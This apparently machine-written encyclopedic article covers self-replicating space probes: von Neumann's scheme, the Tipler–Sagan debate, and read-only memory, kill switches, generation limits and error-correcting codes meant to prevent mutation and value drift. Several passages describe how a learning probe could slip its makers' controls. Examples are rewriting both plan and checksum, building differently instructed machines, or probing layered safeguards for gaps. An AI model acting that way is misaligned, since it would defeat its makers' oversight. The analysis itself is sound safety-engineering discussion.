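# Self-replicating space probes with read-only instructions: protection against value drift and its cost in adaptability

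## Self-replicating probes and the fear that they will change

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds working copies of itself from material it finds. In the usual proposal, it travels to another star, copies itself there several times and sends the copies to other stars. Many writers call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in the late 1940s how a machine could in principle reproduce. Nobody has built one. The idea comes up mostly in the debate over extraterrestrial intelligence, because a single successful probe could in theory fill the galaxy with copies, and no one has found such a machine in the Solar System.

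A probe and its descendants form a lineage, which could keep working for millions of years after its makers had died out. The makers may want the last copy to pursue the goals of the first. Some proposals therefore place a probe's core instructions (the stored information that sets its goals, its limits and the plan for building copies) in memory that the probe can read but not rewrite. This protects the goals against only some kinds of change, and it leaves the probe less able to cope with conditions its designers did not foresee.

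### Von Neumann's scheme

Von Neumann's self-copying machine uses one description of itself both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. The description therefore doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-20th century, describes the machine's parts. A constructor builds any machine whose description it receives on a tape, a copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it, and a controller coordinates the two.

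Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, gives the sequence in symbols. Let A be the constructor, B the copier, C the controller, and φ(X) the tape that describes some machine X. When A + B + C receives φ(X), the controller activates the copier, which makes a second φ(X). It then activates the constructor, which reads the tape and builds X. Last, it links X to the new tape and cuts the pair loose. Nothing prevents X from being A + B + C itself, and in that case the machine produces

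A + B + C + φ(A + B + C)

which is a complete copy, tape included, and can do the same again. *Go Forth and Replicate*, a popular account, compares this to an architect's studio whose blueprint includes a plan for a photocopier. Once the new studio stands, the builders run off a copy of the blueprint and leave it inside. Living cells treat DNA in much the same way: they read it to make proteins, and they copy it for their daughter cells. Von Neumann described the arrangement several years before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

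The double use of the tape also makes errors heritable. The copier does not interpret the tape, so it reproduces a wrong symbol as faithfully as a right one. If it makes an error while copying the parent's tape, the offspring's body will show no sign of it, because the constructor worked from the parent's intact tape. But the offspring carries the altered tape, builds its own offspring from it, and passes it on to them. An unintended change in stored instructions that passes to copies is called a mutation. Damage to a parent's body is not inherited. A parent with a broken antenna can still build offspring with working ones, because the constructor follows the tape, not the parent's present condition.

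Von Neumann wanted machines with "the ability to undergo inheritable mutations", because he hoped that they would grow more complex over the generations and eventually solve hard problems. He therefore allowed for a further component, D, which does work other than reproduction. In a space probe, this work would include the mission. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* illustrates how a mutation in the description of D produces a variant machine in the next generation. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually stop reproduction, but an error in the description of D can change what the machine does without affecting its ability to reproduce.

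Von Neumann's work on self-replication was theoretical. The only detailed design he completed was for a machine on a grid of abstract cells, with about 200,000 cells for the machine and its tape. Nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995. The design left out fuel, energy and self-repair.

### The life of a probe

Von Neumann did not apply his scheme to spacecraft. *More Recent Developments* credits the idea of a self-reproducing spacecraft to J. D. Bernal in 1929. In 1974 the computer scientist Michael Arbib suggested machines that would reproduce each time they had travelled a set distance, so that a sphere of them would spread from the home planet without thinning out. Two detailed proposals followed in 1980. Robert Freitas's *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* was an engineering study. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler wrote the other, and its Catalan version,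 *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (1981), follows the probe from launch to launch.

The cruise is by far the longest stage if the makers have only chemical rockets. Tipler cited Hunter, who had pointed out that a rocket that swings past Jupiter, falls close to the Sun and fires its engine there could leave the Solar System at about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.0003 of the speed of light. At that speed the nearest stars are 10,000 to 100,000 years away. The probe needs little power on the way but must repair itself throughout. On arrival it brakes, then uses an electric engine or a solar sail to search the new system for asteroids, comets and other debris.

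Ellery (2022), in *Self-replicating probes are imminent*, argues that because chemistry is the same everywhere, the asteroids of other systems should resemble those of the Solar System and supply the metals, ceramics, water, carbon compounds and other materials a probe needs. Freitas's probe, REPRO, would carry a robotic factory of about 450 tonnes as its payload. According to Ellery, the factory contains power systems, computers, excavators, haulers, chemical processors, a fabrication laboratory, assembly robots, and testers to verify the work. It first enlarges itself to full capacity and then builds probes, one every 500 years according to *Via Nanotechnology to the Stars* (2005), an article on the interstellar flight website Centauri Dreams. REPRO's fusion engine burns helium-3, which its makers would extract from Jupiter's atmosphere. In Tipler's version, the new probes leave for the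 stars nearest to the one where they were built, while the parent stays behind, explores the system and radios its findings home.

### Why anyone would want one

The makers pay only for the first few probes. Tipler estimated that a slow probe would cost under a billion dollars and the whole programme about three billion, a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme. A fast probe, using a fusion rocket able to brake at its destination, would cost around a hundred times the annual product of the United States, nearly all of it for fuel. Tipler proposed launching one slow, cheap probe with the plans for a fast probe in its memory, and letting it build and fuel the fast ones at its destination. The makers would then wait about 10,000 years for any news. Valdes and Freitas (1980), in *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, found that reproducing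 probes are the better choice for searches of more than 1,000 stars, out to distances beyond 100 light years.

Growth in numbers is very quick. If each probe makes two copies and then carries on itself, the population triples with every generation, and Ellery adds up the generations as

N = 3 + 3² + 3³ + … + 3²⁴ ≈ 424 billion

which is more than enough for every star in the galaxy after only 24 rounds of copying. Distance is the slower constraint. Tipler took stars five light years apart, probes at a twentieth of the speed of light and 100 years to build a copy. Each step then takes 200 years, 100 for the flight and 100 for the building, so the frontier advances 0.025 light years per year and crosses the galaxy in 4 million years. With the chemical rocket it takes about 300 million. Ellery's estimate, for probes at a tenth of light speed that copy themselves within a few years, is roughly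 1 million. Tipler took the galaxy to be at least 11 billion years old, so even his slowest figure is less than 3 per cent of its age.

The figure of 24 generations counts only how many times the population must triple. A frontier that advances five light years at a time needs about 20,000 steps to cover 100,000 light years. A probe at the far edge of the galaxy would then be the product of about 20,000 successive copyings, with far more chances for copying errors than 24 generations would allow.

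### The dispute of the early 1980s

Tipler used these numbers to argue that humanity is alone. Michael Hart had reasoned in 1975 that extraterrestrials, if they existed, would already be here, and Tipler extended this argument to self-replicating probes. He argued that a species able to send radio signals between the stars will have rockets and computers at least as good as those of the 1970s, and within about a century will have a self-reproducing constructor of roughly human intelligence. Almost any reason for sending signals is a better reason for sending probes, he thought, because probes return information whether or not anybody answers. One success would be enough, and the probes would keep spreading even if their makers died out. Because there are no probes in the Solar System, he concluded, nobody ever sent them. Tipler granted that this evidence is not conclusive, since advanced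 visitors could hide.

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 in "The Solipsist Approach to Extraterrestrial Intelligence". They assumed a much higher rate of replication than he had, at which, according to Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012), the probes would by now have begun to consume a huge share of the galaxy's raw material. They argued that any civilization clever enough to build such machines would see that building them was suicidal. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls this the argument from voluntary refrainment. It rests on the danger of mutation. A changed probe might attack its makers' world, or escape every limit on its reproduction and convert all the matter it reached into more probes.

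Sagan and Newman's reply explains the empty sky only if every civilization is careful, because Tipler's argument needs just one reckless civilization in the history of the galaxy. Ellery makes the same objection to all explanations that rely on how societies behave. Sagan and Newman added that prudent civilizations would destroy any self-replicating probes they found, which helps a little, since a careful majority could then police a careless few. Freitas instead concluded in 1983 that an untouched galaxy rules out only civilizations whose technology is greedy and conspicuous, and that there may be millions of others.

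The argument about aliens remains unsettled, but the two sides disagreed less about whether a lineage of probes could go wrong, because Tipler had raised the danger himself. He wrote that copying might be imperfect and that a copy might lack the program that keeps the machine under control. He suggested three responses. The makers could integrate the control program so closely with the rest that any copy without it would fail altogether, much as genetic engineers build restrictions into laboratory cells. They could have the probes found colonies of the makers' own species, and the colonists would destroy any probe that escaped control. Or they could accept the loss of control, on the ground that a machine of human intelligence is a person made of metal and has a right to its freedom.

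Later writers have mostly taken up the built-in restriction. According to Wiley, Tipler argues that engineers can plan a probe's safeguards, whereas organisms have only those that evolution happened to give them. Wiley suggests that a simple checksum might be enough. This is a short number computed from the stored data, and it no longer matches if the data change. A mutated probe would then never become active. Wiley also points out that filling the galaxy takes around 100 billion replications, but a human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never develop cancer. If probes copied themselves only as reliably as cells do, the risk for the whole galaxy should be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

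The comparison with the body offers limited reassurance, because the body succeeds partly by detecting and removing abnormal cells, and probes scattered light years apart have no such protection close at hand. A runaway lineage of probes also has no host whose death would end it, as happens with a tumour. Still, engineers already store and copy data with extremely few errors, and error-correcting codes can lower the rate much further, so a modern designer has good reason to think mutation is manageable.

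### Mutation and value drift

Wiley also argues that if the cancer scenario is unimaginable for a group of brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy, it should be dismissed for intelligent probes too. He may be right, but the comparison raises a different danger, because wise humans change their minds. Tipler's case for letting the machines go free relied on the decline of racism and the widening of human rights, a large change in people's values that required no change in their genes. A lineage of intelligent probes might likewise change its aims while every stored instruction stayed intact.

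A mutation is a change to the instructions written in the probe's memory. For example, a particle of radiation could flip one bit in the stored length of an antenna, changing 12 metres (1100 in binary) to 8 metres (1000). Every later copy would then have the shorter antenna but the same goals.

Value drift is a change over time in the goals that a probe or its descendants actually pursue, whatever the cause. For example, a probe might be instructed to leave living worlds alone. It learns from experience what counts as living and passes what it has learned to its copies. After a thousand barren systems, the lineage treats almost any slime as nonliving chemistry and mines worlds that its makers would have spared, even though the instruction in memory has not changed.

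The two kinds of change overlap when a mutation alters the part of the instructions that sets the probe's goals, the case that troubled Sagan and Newman. A checksum would catch both that mutation and the harmless one in the antenna, but it would detect no error in the probe that mines living worlds. To rule out both kinds of change, Ellery prescribes redundant copies and error-correcting codes against mutation, and a read-only control system so that the probe cannot learn to depart from its instructions.

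## What a read-only design fixes and what it discards

In a fixed design, a probe's core instructions are stored in read-only memory, so the probe cannot rewrite them after its parent has built it. Each new probe also starts without its parent's mutable state, which is everything a probe stores that can change while it runs, such as maps, learned skills and records. A probe may learn, but none of what it learns reaches the next generation. An adaptable design lets a probe rewrite its instructions or pass on what it has learned.

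Two equations express the rules. Let Kₙ stand for the core instructions of a probe in generation n, and Sₙ for its mutable state. Sₙ changes as the probe works and Kₙ does not, and at every copying

Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ and Sₙ₊₁ = S₀

where S₀ is the blank state in which the makers launched the first probe. Every newly built probe then stores exactly what the first one did, whatever its ancestors went through. If only the equation for K holds, habits can pile up over thousands of generations under unchanged instructions, as in the lineage that comes to mine living worlds. If only the equation for S holds, every probe starts fresh, but possibly from altered instructions.

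A reset erases a running probe's mutable state and restarts it from the core instructions, giving it the same blank start. The definition doesn't require resets during a probe's life, though cautious makers might add some.

### Goals, building plan and methods

A probe's designers can make some of what it stores read-only and leave the rest changeable. They can lock its goals, its building plan, or its methods of reasoning and learning, and they can lock any of these without the others.

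Freitas's REPRO keeps its building plan fixed by carrying six Memory Caches, each with a read-only description of the whole starprobe and the instructions for building it. But *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* models the probe's computers on those of Daedalus, an earlier uncrewed starship design, which had to vary the operational goals in their own software during the flight. A descendant of REPRO would therefore have the original physical design but might have different priorities. Sierra's short story *The Halting Problem* imagines the reverse. The hardware has reached version 9084.6 after millions of years of refinement, while the personality algorithms are reset in every new probe to avoid "mind-drift".

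A probe ordered to spare living worlds must first decide which worlds are alive. If its makers fix that goal but let its methods of reasoning change, they have fixed little more than the goal's wording. Fixing the methods as well would require them to decide before launch how the probe should reason about things none of them has ever seen.

### Three ways to keep instructions fixed

The most direct way to make a probe's instructions read-only is to store them in memory that physically cannot change. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, discusses two old kinds of magnetic memory with good records in space. Magnetic core memory stores each bit in a small ring, magnetised clockwise or anticlockwise. It tolerates radiation well, but it is not read-only, because reading a ring resets it and the circuit must then write the bit back. Core rope memory stores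 each bit in the wiring, where a wire through the ring means 1 and a wire around it means 0. No electrical signal can change the wiring, and Ellery suggests core rope for a program that is never supposed to vary.

Core rope is bulky, holding 2.5 million bits per cubic metre by Ellery's figure. Freitas put the plan for REPRO at about 9 trillion bits, which would fill 3.6 million cubic metres of rope, or 360,000 if the rope were ten times as dense. A designer with no better read-only memory might weave only the goals and limits into rope and keep the plan in some denser memory.

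A self-replicating probe carries a factory that can make memory. Even if the probe cannot rethread its existing core rope memory, it could weave a new rope with different contents and install it. Physical read-only memory therefore protects the instructions only if the factory will make no memory except exact copies.

Another way is to store the plan in rewritable memory and check it against a reference before each use, as Wiley's checksum would. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) suggest that a failed check could halt construction, or make the machine mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. Nanotechnology safety guidelines that they helped write also recommend encrypting the plan so that any copying error scrambles all of it. A mutant would then have no usable plan, which is safer than having a slightly different one. But the reference and the checking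 program need protection too, because the check will pass if a fault, or the probe itself, changes both the plan and the stored checksum so that they still match. Checked memory therefore still needs at least a small amount of physically read-only memory.

Makers can also keep the instructions outside the probe and send them when it needs them, an approach called broadcast control. Freitas and Merkle describe a central computer that directs many simple constructors, none of which contains the plan for what it builds. They quote a description of Merkle's constructors as "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Such machines are small, and their operators can quickly switch them to building something new. They also have a safety advantage over machines with their own plans, because they can do nothing by themselves. Freitas and Merkle attribute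 this safety to being able to cut the machine off from something vital, in this case information. Living cells use a similar arrangement. The nucleus sends messenger molecules to as many as ten million ribosomes, the structures that make proteins, and if something blocks the messages, production stops.

The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech Part 3* proposes broadcast control for settling the Solar System, with all the plans kept on Earth. This does not work between stars, because the nearest star is more than four light years away and an operator who waited to see the result of each arm movement could order only one every eight and a half years. Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Unintended Consequences* points out that any new instruction would take years to arrive, and the senders would wait years more to learn whether the probe had followed it. A computer at the destination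 could broadcast the instructions instead, so that a whole star system would need only one stored plan. But that computer would have to carry the plan there in its memory and copy it for the next probe.

Freitas and Merkle mention a compromise in which the machine stores the plan in encrypted form and needs a signal from outside to unlock it. One signal per generation might be practical for a probe that reproduces slowly. REPRO takes about 1,000 years to reproduce, so waiting a few decades for the key would hardly matter near home. On the far side of the galaxy, the key would take tens of thousands of years to arrive, and the makers would still have to be there to send it. Under broadcast control, the instructions could also change if the senders' own goals did.

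### One generation, and where the writing happens

No replicator can have memory that nothing ever writes. Von Neumann's machine must produce a second tape, and a probe must fill the memory of its offspring. "Read-only" describes that memory only from the moment the parent finishes writing it. REPRO is the best case to follow through, because Freitas described its memory in detail:

1. The probe lands a 443-tonne package, SEED, on a moon of a giant planet. Robots leave three of the six caches near the building site and bury the other three in separate rock vaults on the opposite side of the moon, so that no single disaster can destroy them all. Nothing has written to any memory yet, apart from the probe's own records.
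2. The caches near the site switch on for short periods and send blocks of instructions to the main computers. Two caches, picked at random, send the same block, and if they disagree the third breaks the tie. The computers write the block into their ordinary memory, so the construction robots work from a copy that can change.
3. SEED grows for 500 years into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, which spends another 500 years building one new probe. The computers write schedules, surveys and fault reports all this time, and all of it is mutable state.
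4. Before launch, the computers fill six blank caches in the new probe with data taken from at least three of the old ones. Each cache takes about 250 hours. The core instructions of the next generation come into being here.
5. The new caches become read-only, and the probe leaves. In a fixed design, the parent must also make sure that the new probe's ordinary memory contains nothing it has learned.

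If the computers fill the caches one after another, the writing in step 4 takes about two months out of 1,000 years. Freitas's caches protect the plan well for the rest of the time. An error in the working copy from step 2 might give the new probe a faulty part, but the error would not enter the new caches, because the computers read the old caches again for step 4.

Step 4 is still the weak point, and accidental errors are only part of the reason. The computers that carry it out have been running, and perhaps learning, for a thousand years. If their aims have changed, nothing in the old caches can stop them from writing something else into the new ones. A careful designer would use a simple circuit that can only copy one cache to another, and a separate device to compare the result with the originals before launch. Freitas also saw an opportunity in this step. He suggested that two probes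 might meet at the same moon, compare their caches and edit them deliberately, so that the machines would evolve faster. Such probes would need almost the same hardware as a fixed design, but their lineage would be able to adapt.

### Ellery and Eiben's six layers

The most developed engineering proposal for restraining a replicator, Ellery and Eiben's *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019), describes six layers of restraint for a machine that would build lunar industry, and copies of itself, from local materials. If each machine made two offspring per generation, 13 generations would produce about two million machines. Ellery and Eiben took the idea of layers from naval air defence, in which an attacker that gets past the fighter aircraft still has to face missiles and then guns.

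| Layer | How it works on the Moon | Use between stars |
|---|---|---|
| Central production | One facility builds all the replicators | None, since each probe must build its own offspring |
| Salt supply | Earth supplies sodium and chlorine and can stop | None |
| Metal supply | A centre at the lunar south pole supplies tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium and can stop | None |
| Fixed neural weights | The control circuits cannot learn while they run | Possible |
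| Receive-only communication | Replicators cannot transmit to one another | Possible, but parent and offspring still share a building site |
| Error-correcting codes | Extra stored data lets the machine repair damaged instructions | Possible |

The machine keeps its program in magnetic core memory. A 3D printer reads the program and prints it as a circuit of artificial neurons. The active parts would be vacuum tubes, because the Moon can supply the materials for them. Ellery and Eiben chose neural circuits because a conventional processor made of vacuum tubes would be very large. The weights, which set how strongly each input affects a neuron, come from training done beforehand, and the finished circuit cannot adjust them. Ellery and Eiben had tried this with a two-neuron circuit, which steered a small desktop robot around obstacles, but they had not yet managed to print a vacuum tube.

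Fixing the weights is the strictest of the six layers because it restricts the machine's methods as well as its goals. It also raises a practical problem that Ellery and Eiben do not resolve. No two printed circuits are exactly alike, so each needs small adjustments to its weights before it works properly, and a circuit that can make such adjustments can learn. The parent might instead tune each new circuit against a fixed set of tests and then remove the tuning equipment. Eiben's EvoSphere, a proposed system for evolving robots, includes a comparable "nursery" stage, in which newly built robots adapt their behaviour to their bodies. In a self-replicating probe, the nursery would be a second point at which data is written, besides the copying of the instructions, and would need its own safeguards.

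The two supply layers are kill switches. Without salt, the machines cannot make silicone, some of their motor magnets, or the electrolyte they need to extract metals. Without the other supplies, they have no tool steel and no cathodes for their vacuum tubes. Ellery and Eiben admit that central depots would become bottlenecks as the population grew, and that the salt switch would not work on Mars. Ellery wrote in 2022 that the codes would suit an interstellar probe but the kill switches would not. A probe that depended on deliveries from home could hardly reproduce at another star. Its makers could instead give it a stock of some part it cannot make, to divide among its descendants. This would cap their number, but a lineage meant to fill the galaxy would have to start with billions of these parts.

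Ellery and Eiben rejected only central production as impractical, because it gives up most of the appeal of self-replication. They relied mainly on the kill switches and the codes, along with spare copies of the instructions, perhaps five, like the Space Shuttle's five computers. They still thought some divergence was inevitable in a growing population, and that the codes might slow evolution without stopping it.

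They also considered letting the machines learn or evolve within bounds, for example by building some knowledge into the weights before learning starts. They were sceptical, and wrote that "partial control is more dangerous than no control" because it creates an illusion. Taken literally, this would count against their own scheme, in which every layer is partial. But those layers guard against random damage, which is not directed at gaps, so several independent safeguards can make a failure very unlikely. They are less reliable against a learning system, which can keep trying until it finds a gap, possibly one that runs through several layers at once.

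### A limit on generations

In 2022 Ellery added a limit on reproduction that needs no supplies from home. Human cells in culture divide only about 50 times because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter at each division. Ellery proposed giving a probe's memory a similar tail of blank memory cells, with one for each generation the makers will allow. Before copying, the parent physically removes one memory cell from its own tail. It then assembles blank memory for the offspring, with a tail of the same reduced length, and copies the instructions into it. Reproduction stops when the tail is gone. The parent's tail has to shorten too because, unlike a dividing human cell, the parent still exists afterwards and could otherwise copy itself forever.

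In *Engineering Ultimate Self-Protection in Autonomic Agents for Space Exploration Missions*, Sterritt had already proposed self-destruction for software agents, modelled on the programmed death of damaged cells. Ellery's version limits reproduction without destroying the working machine.

The generation limit suits the Moon, where everything happens in one place, much better than it suits a galaxy. For exploring the galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 generations, in which the first probe alone would build 48 offspring. This would produce enough probes, but they wouldn't get far enough. If each probe travels five light years before it reproduces, as in Tipler's example, the expansion ends 120 light years from home. Crossing the galaxy in such steps would take a tail of about 20,000 cells, and a population that tripled each generation would run out of matter long before it reached that limit. Longer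 flights would help, but 24 of them would have to average about 4,000 light years.

Ellery also identified a way the counting could fail. To produce two offspring with tails of equal length, a machine needs a second counter that stops it after the second copy. If that counter jams, the machine will keep copying without limit, which he compares to cancer. As a last defence, he proposes storing a computer virus in the probe's memory that activates when a third copy begins. The virus could set every neural weight to zero, but stray metal whiskers might then reconnect the circuits. Ellery therefore prefers that it retrain the networks to output only their own weights, which leaves them unable to build anything.

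Both devices are hard to combine with read-only memory. The virus works by rewriting stored weights, so it would have no effect on a program woven into core rope. The tail is inherited information designed to change in every generation, so the rule Kₙ₊₁ = Kₙ needs an exception for it. A generation limit also doesn't protect the goals, because a third-generation probe whose goals had changed would have as many copies left as any other probe of that generation. Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, relies on layered error-correcting codes and the generation limit together to prevent the mutations that make probes diverge. The limit can help because errors have fewer successive copyings in which to build up.

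### Two hard cases

If the read-only memory contains a general learning program, the program never changes, but what the probe does depends more and more on what it has learned. The extreme case is a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. It has a fixed table of rules but can carry out any computation, because the description of the computation is on a tape that it can rewrite. A probe whose fixed instructions amounted to "run whatever program is in mutable memory" would follow the rule about K perfectly, but the rule would not limit the probe's behavior.

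A probe of this kind still has a fixed design as long as its offspring start blank. But the design determines only how each probe starts out, and it may then run for a long time. Freitas thought that a REPRO factory might keep working for 5,000 years and launch nine probes. Ellery argues that a self-replicating probe needs a capable artificial intelligence to work at all, so makers cannot simply leave out the learner, and that they must somehow limit the harm it could do. Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) describes a "Philosopher" probe that designs whatever it needs, and raises the question of whether such a machine might alter itself until it endangered the mission or its creators. Read-only memory would stop the Philosopher from editing its own instructions, but the probe could still design and build a different machine with different instructions. To prevent this, the fixed instructions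 must also forbid the constructor to build any replicator except an exact copy.

Mutable state must include anything that one probe writes and a later one reads, wherever it is stored. Suppose a probe adds nothing to its offspring's memory but leaves notes for later probes in a vault on some moon. Both equations hold when the offspring leaves, but once it has read the notes, it may hold all of its parent's opinions. Freitas and Merkle count it against a replicator's safety if it can pass more versatile memory stores to its offspring, and the vault is such a store even though it lies outside the machine.

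Some notes are riskier than others. A later probe can test a list of nickel deposits by digging, and a false entry wastes some of its time. A note that a certain kind of slime does not count as life is much harder to test, and it changes which worlds the probe spares under its instruction to spare living ones. Makers might allow the first kind of note and forbid the second, but the fixed instructions would then have to include a way to distinguish them. By the strict definition, a lineage that reads notes of either kind has an adaptable design, even if no probe in it has ever changed its core instructions.

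## Mutation: keeping the stored instructions intact

A probe that never rewrites its core instructions can still lose them, because radiation flips bits, memory wears out and copying introduces errors. To protect the instructions, the probe stores them with redundant data, so that it can reconstruct damaged parts from the intact ones.

### How a code restores damaged text

The simplest form of redundancy is repetition with a majority vote. The probe stores every bit three times. At regular intervals it reads the three copies, takes the value that at least two of them share, and writes that value over any copy that differs. Because each repair restores all three copies, the probe loses a bit only if two of them flip between one repair and the next. If it never rewrote the bad copies, a flip in one copy this year and in another a century later could make the majority value wrong.

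Tripling the memory is expensive. An error-correcting code needs less, because each extra bit depends on several data bits at once. The Hamming code, one of the simplest, adds three check bits to every four data bits. Take the antenna length of 12 metres, which the probe stores as 1100, and call the four bits a, b, c and d. The probe chooses the check bits so that each of these groups contains an even number of 1s:

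- a, b, d and the first check bit, which must be 0
- a, c, d and the second check bit, which must be 1
- b, c, d and the third check bit, which must be 1

The memory then holds 1100 011. If radiation turns b into a 0, the length reads 8 metres, but the first and third groups now contain an odd number of 1s while the second is still even. Only b belongs to the first and third groups and not to the second, so the probe flips b back. Each of the seven bits, including the check bits, produces its own pattern of odd groups when flipped, so the probe can correct any single flip. Tripling would need twelve bits for the same protection.

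Two flips among the same seven bits defeat the code, because the pattern then points to the wrong bit. Engineers measure a code's strength by its distance, the smallest number of places in which two valid texts can differ. A code with distance d can correct e errors as long as

2e + 1 ≤ d

because a text with e errors is then still closer to the original than to any other valid text. The Hamming code has distance 3 and corrects one error.

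Ellery and Eiben are particularly interested in Reed–Solomon codes, which work on symbols of several bits instead of single bits. The version in the international standard for spacecraft adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols. It can correct any 16 wrong symbols and takes only 14 per cent more storage. It also handles bursts of damage well, since a run of neighbouring bad bits may affect only one or two symbols. For fast data links, the standard combines it with a second code that adds redundant bits continuously. Designers can nest any number of codes like this, and Ellery and Eiben note that the error rate falls exponentially while the overhead rises only linearly. A self-replicating probe must also be able to build the decoder. They describe a decoder for the continuous code with 514 artificial neurons, the kind of circuit that their lunar machine would print.

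These codes are based on the noisy-channel theorem, which shows that for a long enough text, a fixed multiple of extra storage can make the chance of error as small as anyone wants. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022), a report on whether advanced AI could keep institutions and their goals stable for millions of years, uses the theorem to argue that stored values need not decay. The report also addresses errors in the voting itself. A computer can split a calculation into parts, run each part several times on separate hardware, and pass the most common result to the next part. If the original calculation takes w operations, the protected one takes a number proportional to w log w, which is practical even when w is huge.

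### A petabyte for a billion years

Finnveden and colleagues link to a calculation of how much extra storage would keep one petabyte intact for a billion years. A petabyte is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, nearly 900 times the size of the plan for Freitas's REPRO. The calculation assumes that errors occur at a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, as in ordinary working memory, and that a computer repairs every bit by majority vote once a day.

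A billion years is 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, so a single unrepeated bit survives with probability

exp(−1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ × 3.65 × 10¹¹) ≈ 0.4%

With three copies, the computer loses a bit only when two copies flip on the same day. There are three possible pairs, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)². With five copies, three must flip on the same day, and there are ten possible trios, so the daily chance is 10 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)³.

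| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit in a billion years | Result for the whole petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Almost every bit flips at least once |
| 3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About two million errors |
| 5 | 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | No errors, with probability about 99.99% |

With three copies, any particular bit is very unlikely to fail, but the petabyte has so many bits that some still do. Adding two more copies reduces the expected number of errors by a factor of about twenty billion.

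Voting between neighbouring bits does not help if an earthquake destroys the whole computer, so the calculation adds separate sites. Suppose that each site has a 0.1% chance of being destroyed on any day, or about one loss every three years, and that the owners replace it within a day by copying another site. With five sites, all five must fail on the same day to lose the data. The chance of that is (0.001)⁵ per day, which leaves about a 99.96% chance that at least one site survives throughout the billion years. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of text.

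The result depends on errors being independent. Finnveden and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for small hardware faults but not for events such as a meteorite strike, which would affect every bit in a computer at once. The method also requires power for the daily repairs and a supply of new memory, because an error-correcting code cannot recover text from a magnetic disk that has lost its magnetism. On Earth, a functioning civilisation would provide both.

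### The unpowered cruise

A probe between stars has no such supplier. If it switches its memory off for the whole flight, it can't repair damage as it builds up. With five copies, the expected number of errors then grows as the cube of the flight time. At the error rate above, a petabyte would have about a 1% chance of any error after 100 years, the flight time of Tipler's fast probe. After 10,000 years, the shortest flight for his chemical rocket, about 13,000 bits would be wrong.

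Those figures use the error rate of a computer on Earth, where the atmosphere and magnetic field block most cosmic radiation. If the rate in deep space were 100 times higher, five copies would end up with a million times as many errors, or about 13,000 even on the 100-year flight. One energetic particle can also flip several neighbouring bits, so a designer should keep the copies of each bit well apart.

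Waking briefly to make repairs helps a great deal. With seven copies and one repair a year, a probe could carry the petabyte for 10,000 years at the hundredfold error rate with about a 1 in 4,000 chance of any error. This requires the probe's clock, power source and voting circuit to still work after 10,000 years, which is less certain than the calculation itself.

A probe in flight can't store copies of its instructions at separate sites, because every copy travels in the same vehicle. This matters less for a lineage than it would for an archive, because a probe that hits a rock has no descendants and the other probes carry on. The makers of a fixed design have more to fear from a probe that arrives in working order with altered instructions.

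Strictly read-only memory rules out the daily repair, which rewrites damaged bits. A probe can still take a majority vote whenever it reads, but the damaged bits stay damaged. Repair happens only when the probe reproduces and writes the majority version into fresh memory for its offspring, so the interval between repairs becomes a whole generation. If a generation lasts 10,000 years, five copies of a plan as long as REPRO's would collect about 15 errors at the Earth rate, while nine copies would have less than one chance in a million of any error. Designers could instead use core rope, because radiation cannot rewire it. They could also allow one simple circuit to restore a bit to the majority value and do nothing else, although the memory would then no longer be strictly read-only.

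### Generations and copyings

Storage errors accumulate with time, and copying errors with the number of copies. If a single probe and all its descendants each make one copy per round, the population doubles every round and passes 10¹¹, roughly one probe for every star in the galaxy, after 37 rounds. Each probe is then at most 37 copies removed from the first, but producing the whole population has taken about 10¹¹ copies.

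Let q be the chance that making one copy introduces an undetected error. The risk to any one line of descent is at most about 37q, while the expected number of mutations in the whole population is 10¹¹q. If q is one in a billion, a given line has at most about a 1 in 27 million chance of picking up an error, but the expected number of mutations across the galaxy is about 100.

Ellery (2024) argues in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence) that copying has to stay accurate over only 23 generations. Counting generations is the right way to estimate how many probes still carry the original plan. But Sagan and Newman feared a single runaway mutant, and that risk depends on the total number of replications, which Wiley puts at 10¹¹. Even for a typical probe, 23 generations is too few if the number of generations depends on the distance to be covered,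 because a probe at the far edge of the galaxy would then be the result of about 20,000 successive copyings.

Ellery and Eiben consider an error rate of one bit in 10¹⁵ desirable for self-replicating machines. They say space systems routinely achieve one in 10⁹, and the stricter rate allows for a population of up to a million machines, since a million times 10⁻¹⁵ is 10⁻⁹. By their figures, spacecraft communications typically get one bit in 10⁶ wrong, and the error rate in copying human DNA is about 10⁻⁸.

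The length of the plan matters too, as Ellery and Eiben acknowledge. If R is the error rate per symbol and L the number of symbols, the fraction of perfect copies is

F = e^(−RL)

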